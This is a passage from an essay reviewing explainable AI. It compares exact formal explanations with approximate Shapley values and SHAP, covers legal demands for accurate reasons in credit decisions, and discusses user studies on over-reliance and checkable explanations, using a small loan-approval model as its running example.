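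Someone must also decide which alternative cases the guarantee has to cover. Huang and Marques-Silva use a model with three numerical inputs that returns yes when the first is between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. They explain the case where all three inputs equal 1. If the inputs can take any value, only fixing all three guarantees a yes. If the combined change in the inputs can be no more than 1, fixing the first is enough. The longer explanation covers cases that may never occur, but the shorter one gives no guarantee for cases that differ a lot from the one explained.

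Marques-Silva doesn't accept that Rudin's readable models remove the need for such proofs. Suppose the bank writes its rule as a decision tree that checks the credit record first. If the record is clean, the tree checks income. If it isn't, the tree checks collateral and then income. An applicant can then get a loan by the path "poor record, collateral, sufficient income". Collateral and sufficient income guarantee the loan whatever the record, but someone reading the path could easily think the poor record contributed. *No silver bullet* argues that the number of unnecessary conditions on such a path can grow with the number of inputs, and that people can't reliably remove them by inspection. Programs can do so very quickly for decision trees, so this is a reason to add computed explanations to readable models rather than to give up readable models.

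### Shapley values and sampling error

An abductive explanation doesn't tell the officer how much each input mattered. For that, most developers use Shapley values. Let N be the set of inputs and n their number. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

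where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when i joins the inputs already in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In the small loan model, count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and suppose the three inputs are independent and each is true half the time. With nothing known about the applicant, the average output is 3/8. It is 3/4 once the program knows that income is sufficient, 1/2 if it knows only that the record is clean or only that there is collateral, and still 1/2 if it knows both of these but not income. Income together with either of the others brings it to 1. Three inputs have only six orders, so it is easy to write out every contribution:

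| Order in which the inputs are added | Income | Record | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, collateral | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income, collateral, record | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Record, income, collateral | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Record, collateral, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Collateral, income, record | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Collateral, record, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

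The three values add up to 15/24, which is the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 3/8. The record and the collateral have equal values because the model treats them identically.

Programs that average a random sample of orders, instead of all of them, can lose this equality. A program that drew only the first order in the table would report 3/8 for income, 1/4 for the record and 0 for the collateral. The officer would conclude that the record mattered and the collateral didn't, but the difference comes entirely from the draw. When income is added first, whichever of the other two is added last contributes nothing.

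More draws shrink the error, but slowly. The typical error of an average, its *standard error*, is σ/√m, where m is the number of draws and σ is the standard deviation of a single draw, here √5/24, or about 0.093. A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 87 draws, and each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as much computation, so a standard error of 0.001 takes about 8,700.

The false difference between equal inputs also persists over many draws. After 100 draws, the gap between the estimates for the record and the collateral has a standard error of about 0.018, roughly a fifth of the true value of either. The program will nearly always rank one above the other, and another run may reverse the order. An officer who compares two nearly identical applications could see different "main reasons" purely by chance.

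Sampling isn't always necessary. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that quickly computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and collections of trees, but only for one particular choice of v. Where sampling is unavoidable, a program can at least estimate how large the error might be. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) uses an algorithm in which the user chooses a maximum error and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and the program calculates how many orders to draw.

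### How close SHAP comes to the exact values

The best-known tool for this kind of explanation is SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for almost any model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, tested the accuracy of its estimates. They trained decision trees on six public datasets in which every input and output is yes or no, then converted each tree into a logical circuit for which a program can compute exact Shapley values. They ran SHAP on data drawn evenly from all possible inputs, so that both calculations used the same assumptions.

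SHAP did not reproduce the exact values in any of the 3,200 cases. Huang and Marques-Silva had partly expected this, and thought the order of the features' importance mattered more to a person making a decision. SHAP ranked the features correctly in 113 cases, or 3.53%.

That figure makes SHAP look worse than it is. The models had six to ten inputs, so each ranking involved 15 to 45 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order counted as a failure even if both inputs were unimportant. Eight pairs or fewer were wrong in about 70% of cases, and more than eight in the rest. The result is still bad for anyone who reads small differences in SHAP values as real. But Huang and Marques-Silva did not report how often SHAP misidentified the one or two most important inputs, which a loan officer would mostly look at.

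### Exact values that mislead

While checking SHAP against exact Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva found a problem with the exact values themselves. They call an input *relevant* if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of the output, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Irrelevant inputs often have nonzero Shapley values, although one might expect those values to be zero.

The small loan model shows a mild version of this. It refuses an applicant who has a clean record and collateral but too little income. Insufficient income guarantees refusal, so the other two inputs make no difference, yet their exact Shapley values are 1/24 each, against −11/24 for income. An officer might wrongly conclude that the record and the collateral worked in the applicant's favour. This does little harm because income still has by far the largest value in magnitude.

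In other models the order itself is wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva examined all 65,536 possible functions with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, each at all 16 combinations of inputs. In about 62% of the functions, at least one combination had an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one. One such combination is enough for a function to count, and their totals imply that the fault occurred in only about 10% of all combinations. In the trees trained on data, it occurred in between 3% and 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

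*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a still simpler example, a model with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 3/2 when B is yes and −1/2 when B is no. When both inputs are yes, A alone guarantees the output of 1, and B is irrelevant.

The exact Shapley values are 0 for A and 1/4 for B. When neither input is known, the average output is 3/4. Revealing A first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Revealing B first raises it to 5/4, and revealing A afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The gain and the loss cancel, so A gets no credit. B gains 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 1/4. Changing A alone would change the output, while changing B alone would not. But a reader who sees a correctly calculated zero beside A will probably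 think that A didn't matter.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that functions with such faults exist for any number of inputs above two or three, so the problem doesn't disappear as models grow. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with continuous inputs and outputs. These proofs establish only that bad cases exist, and in several of the examples the zeros arise because the numbers were chosen to cancel. The six datasets are artificial test problems rather than records of real applicants, and the calculations treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, so none of this shows how often a bank's model would mislead its loan officers in practice.

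Defenders of Shapley values can also object to the standard of comparison. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading when it is zero for a relevant input or nonzero for an irrelevant one. But a Shapley value measures how much knowing an input shifts the model's average output, and knowing B does shift it. That number helps explain why this case scored higher than average. Officers and applicants usually want to know what fixed the output or what could have changed it, which the number doesn't show, so the criticism of Shapley values has force even though part of it rests on a definition.

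Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but attribute the problem to v, the function that assigns a value to each set of inputs. They propose a new v in which v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. An input then gets credit only when adding it to a set completes a guarantee, so irrelevant inputs always score zero. In the two-input model, A scores 1 and B scores 0. For the loan applicant who has everything, income scores 2/3, and the record and the collateral score 1/6 each.

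The new scores can differ greatly from SHAP's. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under each method on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no overlap. Agreement averaged 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.37 for one based on census records, and was zero for images of handwritten digits. For the flowers and the census records, they ran SHAP in a mode that goes through every combination of inputs instead of sampling orders. Most of the disagreement on those two datasets must therefore come from the change in definition, so more computing would not remove it.

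In practice, the corrected scores are approximate too. Nobody has a fast way to compute them exactly, so the program estimates them by sampling orders, with a stated limit on the error. For complex models, it also tests whether a set of inputs guarantees the output only against a sample of cases, and a counterexample may exist outside that sample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation is accurate for the data but may not be accurate for the model. This is a substantial retreat from proof by the people who have argued hardest for it, though the corrected scores still estimate a better-chosen quantity.

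That may well help the officer more than an exact value of the wrong quantity. Chen and colleagues' results for body mass index support the same conclusion, since two correct calculations gave different answers. A bank that computes exact Shapley values removes the false difference between the record and the collateral, but not the zero beside A.

### Accurate reasons in standards and law

Official bodies have also asked for accurate reasons, though they focus more on faithfulness than on exact calculation. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues voluntary technical guidance, published four principles for explainable AI. One of them, *explanation accuracy*, is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that produced it. NIST treats this accuracy as separate from whether the output is right, and accepts that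 simple explanations are enough for some audiences.

US credit law is more specific. Regulation B requires a lender who refuses an application to give the main reasons, and the official commentary says those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender therefore can't cite heavy debts if its model didn't use them, even if the applicant has them. A Shapley value would also be a poor basis for a refusal letter if it attributed influence to an input the model doesn't use, as one of Chen and colleagues' two definitions did.

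Under the commentary, lenders may choose how to pick the main reasons. They may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different lists, though both would contain only factors the model scored. The rule therefore excludes invented reasons but doesn't settle which true reasons matter most. Critics and defenders of Shapley values disagree on that question.

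In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The Court held that EU data protection law entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. It also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complete copy of the model would therefore not be enough either, even though it would be exact.

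The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the law by telling customers how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Marques-Silva's *contrastive explanations* provide this kind of information. Each is a minimal set of inputs that could change the output while the other inputs stayed fixed. For the applicant refused by the small loan model, the only such set contains just income, which the bank could explain in one sentence.

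## The case that a good approximation serves people better

The Court of Justice preferred a concise explanation to a complete formula. Many researchers in explainable AI would go further and say that a good approximation usually serves people better than an exact explanation. For many models, an exact explanation takes too long to compute, and it often includes too many inputs. People also rarely explain things to each other exactly.

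### What exact explanations cost

The Shapley formula needs the model's average output for every set of inputs. Twenty inputs form about a million sets, which a computer can handle, but a hundred form more than 10^30. An exact method for a model with many inputs therefore needs a shortcut. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that shortcuts generally exist only for models whose structure a program can exploit, such as decision trees and linear models.

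Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out when exact Shapley values can be computed by a fast method, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They proved other cases to be *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for them would also give fast methods for a large family of problems where none has been found. A fast method exists for a single decision tree, and for a group of trees whose scores the model adds up, if the definition breaks the correlations between inputs. If the definition keeps the correlations found in a real dataset, the problem is NP-hard even for one tree. A bank would therefore need far more computation to use this second definition, the one that gave body mass index credit for a prediction it had no part in. Exact values are hard to compute under either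 definition for neural networks and for groups of trees that vote on a class.

Explanations that come with a proof have a similar problem. A minimal abductive explanation isn't always the smallest one. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), this is because the number of feature sets to search grows exponentially in both cases, and in a neural network it is hard even to check whether a single set guarantees the output.

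| Model | Exact Shapley values | A minimal explanation with a guarantee | The smallest such explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fast if the definition breaks correlations | Fast | Hard |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Harder still |

Explanation problems that are hard in the worst case can be much quicker to solve in ordinary cases. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) computed minimal explanations for random forests on 17 public datasets, and the average time never exceeded about two seconds. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common type of optimisation problem are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s because algorithms and hardware have improved. A bank that scores applications with trees therefore has little excuse to say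 that such explanations take too long to compute.

Exact explanations of neural networks are slow to compute. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) sped up the search for them by merging neurons that behave alike. Any set of pixels that guarantees the output of the smaller network also guarantees that of the original, and the program restores neurons only where the smaller network is too crude to give an answer. Even so, one explanation took about 2 minutes for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a small photograph and nearly 3 hours for a traffic sign, down from six and a half hours without merging.

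*FAME* describes a faster method that uses cautious estimates of the network's output to discard many pixels at once. For one traffic-sign network, it found an explanation with a guarantee in 7 seconds, compared with 185 for the previous best method, though its explanation may include unnecessary pixels. But these networks are tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters. One of the digit readers has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the largest network in the study is a compact image classifier. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies a network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, as a central obstacle to computing exact Shapley values, even in networks with very simple weights. The guarantees are also limited to images in which each pixel changes very slightly.

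For large neural networks, people currently have to choose between an approximation and no explanation. That is a good reason to put up with approximations, but it doesn't show that people are better off with them when an exact explanation is available.

### Explanations too long to use

Length is a drawback even when an explanation is quick to compute. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva explained several random forests, one of which used German credit records with 21 inputs for each loan applicant. Explanations with a guarantee named 12.3 of those inputs on average. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) compares such lengths with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold "seven, plus or minus two" items in mind. The comparison is loose, because a loan officer can reread the reasons instead of memorising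 them, but she still has to weigh about twelve together, which is a lot.

A *probabilistic explanation* shortens the list by allowing exceptions. In the small loan model, income with a clean record guarantees approval. Income alone doesn't, but the model refuses only those applicants with sufficient income who have neither a clean record nor collateral, which is one in four if each is present half the time. Income alone therefore has a rule precision of 75%. If T is the lowest acceptable rule precision, a set of inputs S is enough when

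Pr( f(x) = f(a) | x matches a on all the inputs in S ) ≥ T

As before, f is the model and a is the applicant. Setting T to 100% gives the earlier guarantee, which requires the program to name two inputs. If T is 75%, the program only needs to name income.

The program starts from the result this applicant actually received, so the exceptions to its explanation are always other applicants. "Approved because of income" does little harm if the officer only wants the gist of this decision, but it misleads her if she treats it as a rule for the next applicant, who may have the same income but neither a clean record nor collateral.

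On the German credit data, allowing exceptions cut the average explanation from 12.3 inputs to 3.2, at an average rule precision of 97%, so about three-quarters of the inputs were there only to cover the remaining 3% or so of cases. This is the most persuasive result for the approximation view, but the savings vary widely. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues looked separately at decision-tree explanations that named more than seven inputs. Requiring only 95% precision shortened them from 10 inputs to 5 for a spam filter, but only from 8.9 to 8.7 for a model that recognises letters. Across all the cases they tested, exact explanations averaged between 4.4 and 8.2 inputs, depending on the dataset, so many of them needed no shortening.

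A shorter explanation can also take longer to compute. On the credit data, the exact explanation took 0.36 seconds and the short one 5.4. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that, for decision trees, finding a minimal explanation that allows exceptions is NP-hard, although finding an exact one is fast. One difficulty is that adding a true fact can lower an explanation's precision. Suppose the small loan model refuses an applicant who has a clean record and collateral but too little income. The model refuses 62.5% of all possible applicants, but only 50% of those with a clean record, so naming the record makes the explanation longer and less precise. A program that drops one input at a time can therefore miss a shorter explanation. Izza and colleagues accept this risk, and on their decision trees this quicker method gave a minimal explanation in at least 96% of cases.

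The stated precision can also mislead, because these studies treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which isn't true among real applicants. If 80% of a bank's applicants with sufficient income had clean records and 60% had collateral, independently of each other, income alone would have a precision of 92% instead of 75%. The bank would have to measure precision among its own applicants before showing it to anyone. An officer might also mistake a precision of 97% for the chance that the advice is right, when it only describes how often the explanation matches the model.

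### Selective and idealised explanations

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things. He concluded that people seldom give or expect all the causes of an event. They select one or two, depending on which alternative outcome they have in mind. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan generally wants to know what made the difference between refusal and approval. If the loan officer answers "too much debt", nobody calls the answer inaccurate for leaving out the other factors the bank considered.

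But a selective explanation need not be approximate. "Too much debt" can be exactly true while leaving out everything else, and Marques-Silva's contrastive explanations are both selective and exact. Miller's review therefore supports short explanations, but not false ones.

The philosophy of science offers a defence of false explanations. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that some falsehoods help people understand. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law explains why a sealed can may burst when it is heated. Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) applies this idea to simple models used to explain a black box. Critics such as Rudin object that these models work differently from the black box they are supposed to explain. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models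 also misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it.

The analogy to the ideal gas law has a weak point. Engineers know that the law fails at high pressure and low temperature, and roughly by how much, but a loan officer who reads a simplified explanation usually doesn't know where it fails.

### Tests on people

If people prefer and benefit from simplification, experiments should show it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) studied 17 people who used a music recommender that explained its choices. They separately varied the explanations' *soundness*, which is how truthful each part is, and *completeness*, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. Each participant saw explanations that were high on both, moderate on both, or high on one and low on the other.

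More complete explanations helped participants understand how the recommender worked and seemed to them more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Both findings count against the approximation view, since heavy simplification didn't make the explanations easier to use. But only about four people saw each version, and an explanation with very low soundness is much less accurate than one with a rule precision of 97%.

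Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested explanations that left out details without saying anything false. They showed 100 people a robot's route across grid maps, with several kinds of explanation. A full explanation listed every move, while a selective one listed only the moves where the choice of direction mattered and added that all other decisions led to equivalent routes. People spent less time on the selective explanation, but they said they understood it less well and were less confident that it was correct. When asked to choose, 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% the selective one. Chen, Boggess and Feng suggest that the full list looked better supported because it seemed to contain more information. Adding a reason to a single move, such as that it led to the shortest route, did raise trust.

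In the example given, the full explanation has only seven steps and the selective one has four, so there was little length to save. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. People can distrust a short explanation that omits nothing important, but this result may not hold for a list of twelve reasons or a route of several hundred moves.

The largest of these studies involved people whose work resembles the loan officer's. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as credit applications and financial transactions. Each case came with a model's risk score and either no explanation or a chart of Shapley values under one of eight definitions. All the values were approximate because fraud systems have only milliseconds to respond, so a neural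 network predicted them in one step. The input it ranked most important matched the top input from a slower, more careful estimate in 53% to 90% of cases, depending on the definition.

No definition made the reviewers reliably more accurate. Three of the definitions clearly raised the reviewers' confidence, which is a warning sign of over-reliance when accuracy doesn't also improve. With the definition that had the largest effect, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation.

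Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the mathematical scores used to grade explanations predicted how people responded. To score faithfulness, researchers typically remove inputs in order of their claimed importance and measure how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another score measures how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. None of the scores was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence, and people reported lower confidence when explanations concentrated on fewer inputs.

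This gives neither side much support. If an explanation can score better on faithfulness without being any clearer to its readers, making a nearly exact explanation fully exact probably helps them little too. But the concentrated explanations that the approximation view recommends did no better, and no approximate explanation was reliably more useful than a bare risk score. The audit compared different definitions, all approximated in the same way, so it didn't directly compare exact values with approximate ones.

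The study could also have missed an effect that matters in practice. For one of the definitions that raised confidence, the result is uncertain enough that an analyst who is right 80% of the time without an explanation might be right from about 74% to 86% of the time with one.

### When an approximation is acceptable

Defenders of exactness can accept much of this and still insist that an approximation have a known limit on its error and that the user be told what it is. Marques-Silva co-wrote both studies of probabilistic explanations described above, so even the leading advocate of proofs doesn't reject approximation as such.

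The first condition excludes some popular tools. Anchors, a widely used program, finds short rules by sampling and aims by default for a rule precision of 95%. Izza and colleagues tested it on decision trees, where they could calculate the true precision. Even when Anchors sampled in the same way that they measured precision, its average precision was below 95% on six of seven datasets, and on one it was 32%. Depending on the dataset, the tree had not used between 17% and 86% of the inputs that Anchors named for a case. An officer who read such an explanation would be studying facts that played no part in the advice.

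Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors on neural networks and found that its explanations guaranteed the output for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. This standard is stricter than the one Anchors is designed to meet, which is a high rate of agreement rather than a guarantee. The decision-tree results are more damaging because they show Anchors falling short of the agreement rate it was designed to reach.

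A limit on the error need not be expensive. To estimate a rule's precision, a program can draw random applicants who meet the rule's conditions and count how often the model gives the same output. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva use a standard bound for the number of draws,

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. To be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the program needs 738 draws, and to be within 1 point it needs about 18,400. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so checking one rule takes no more draws for a large model than for a small one. Searching among many rules takes more, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

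Some explanations can also be made clearer while remaining exact. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) replace single values with the widest ranges that still guarantee the output. Instead of reading that the model approves any applicant with a clean record and an income of exactly $52,300, an officer might read that it approves any applicant with a clean record and an income above $48,000. The second explanation covers far more applicants with the same number of inputs.

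The second condition, telling the user, has much less evidence. The screen might read, "Income alone is enough for about three in four applicants." None of these studies tested whether such a sentence makes people more careful about the exceptions. It might instead reassure them, just as people in Dzindolet's experiments were reassured by knowing why an aid might err.

An experiment could settle much of this. Loan officers would receive the same advice from the same model, but their screens would show one of five things: no explanation, a full exact explanation, a short exact one, a short approximation with its error rate, or the same approximation without the rate. The researchers would score the officers' decisions separately for right and wrong advice, and also ask the officers to predict what the model would do with new applicants, some of them exceptions to the short rule. If officers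 with the approximation decided as well as those with the full explanation, and faster, the case for approximation would be strong. If they did worse on the exceptions, but only when the screen left out the error rate, the defenders of exactness would be right to demand that the rate be disclosed. If the short exact version did best, the dispute would be mainly about length.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% takes about 1,090 decisions for each version, even if the decisions are independent. The audit's 3,735 reviews, spread evenly over eight definitions and a control, come to about 415 each.

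## The case that explanations should help people check the advice

An explanation can be short, faithful and exact and still leave the loan officer unable to tell whether the advice is right. Many researchers who study decision-making think this problem matters more than any inexactness. They believe the main failure is over-reliance, in which explanations make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, and that exactness alone does nothing to prevent it. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps people check the advice.

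### Explanations that raise acceptance

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings, with photographs, technical details and advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also read explanations of the advice. This half followed right advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for those who saw no explanations. People without explanations rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases, and the rate was almost the same with explanations, although the true rate with them could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%.

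Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Seeing these made them 4.9 percentage points more likely to accept right advice but 6.1 points less likely to reject wrong advice. At those rates, the extra information improves decisions only if the advice is right more than about 55% of the time. The effect came from cases where the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, participants rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%, even though the model was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted.

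The same experiment also shows that over-reliance is not the only problem. Participants followed wrong advice in about 15% of all decisions, but they rejected right advice in about 21%. Even the group with the most information decided correctly only 66.9% of the time and would have done better by always following the model.

Explanations may also reduce reliance on wrong advice in one way while increasing it in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations were directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. But they also made people think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both judgments were associated with more such cases. The researchers assigned explanations at random but could not do the same for these judgments,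 so the evidence for the indirect effects is weaker.

### A trial with hospital clinicians

US regulators had hoped that clinicians would catch a medical AI's mistakes if they could review its reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their accuracy was 73.0% on the two patients they assessed without AI.

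They then assessed six more patients with advice from AI models. The advice came from a standard model for three of the patients and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw the models' attributions as coloured heatmaps laid over the X-ray.

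| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The result therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, though even a 7.2-point gain would leave about a third of the accuracy loss caused by the biased models.

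The result is awkward for the demand for faithfulness because the heatmaps revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that her team had thought this obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. Clinicians may have missed the fault, or seen it without understanding what it meant for the diagnosis, but the trial doesn't show which. The trial was also an online survey in which no patient's health was at stake, so clinicians may have taken less care than they would on a ward.

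Heatmaps add little to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical research, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they saw a heatmap as well. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

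### The verification argument

Fok and Weld argue that results like these occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the advice is correct. Their standard for success is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. A program reports that there is a way out, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can only trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In many hard computing problems, too, finding a solution may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one is quick.

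Advice that people can check is useful even when it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly alone and gets advice that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the advice is right, she accepts it in those cases and relies on herself in the rest. Her accuracy becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

which is better than either could do alone.

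Most explanations in use describe how the model reached its output, which seldom helps people check whether the output is correct. Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights may be perfectly faithful to the model's reasoning, but a person who reads only them won't learn that the review ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer.

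To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations failed to achieve complementary performance. In three they achieved it, but did just as well with only the advice and the AI's stated confidence. The remaining five are the only clear successes, and the only results in which Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people check the advice.

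The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld were sorting experiments whose results were already known. Their successes also come from mazes and questions with definite answers, which may differ from predicting crime or loan defaults in ways other than whether explanations help people check the advice. Testing one of their predictions would provide better evidence. They expect that when a person must say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the route to the recommended exit won't produce complementary performance, but drawing the shortest route to each exit will. A single route shows only that the recommended exit is reachable, so the person needs all three to compare the distances.

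### Checking as a weighing of effort

Even when people can check advice, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person checks when

p × d × B > C

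Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, B is the benefit of correcting it, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose the loan system is wrong 20% of the time, a check would catch half its errors, and correcting one saves the bank $300. Checking is worth $30 a file. If a check takes a loan officer an hour, at $40 an hour, she should skip it. If the explanation points her to the relevant payslip and the check takes ten minutes, it costs about $7 and is well worth doing.

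This account suggests why exact explanations may not help. Replacing an estimated Shapley value with an exact one hardly changes the effort of checking the advice or the chance of finding an error. An explanation that comes with a guarantee but lists twelve inputs instead of three may even increase the effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

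In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, presumably because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests that people accept wrong advice partly because checking isn't worth the effort.

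In the comparison that bears most on the dispute about exactness, some participants saw a route as a highlighted line and others saw it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". Both described every step, so neither was more exact, but people who read the list followed wrong advice more often and did no better than people who had no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw that version, so zero is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with the other results.

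People will also accept a smaller reward to make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered participants 100 credits to solve a maze with advice alone, or fewer credits to solve it with an explanation as well. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted line than for written directions.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and every maze has a definite answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as Shapley values don't necessarily show people whether a prediction is true. Their experiments show that people will use an easy and conclusive check, but a loan officer seldom has one.

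### How much accuracy checking requires

People who want checkable explanations agree with the defenders of exactness that a person can check only what the explanation states accurately. If the screen cites a payslip dated 3 August, the officer can look for it. If the date is wrong, she wastes her time, and if the payslip belongs to someone else, she may accept a mistake as confirmed. A vague statement such as "employment history is a concern" gives her nothing to look up.

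But the accuracy this requires is mostly factual correctness, and the two views differ on this point. Fok and Weld point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification is unfaithful, since it isn't how they found the answer, but it is still useful if someone else can check it. A faithful explanation may also persuade people to follow wrong advice. Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's debts, and the debts are real, but the applicant would have repaid the loan. The officer can confirm that the explanation is true and still make the wrong decision, perhaps with more confidence than before.

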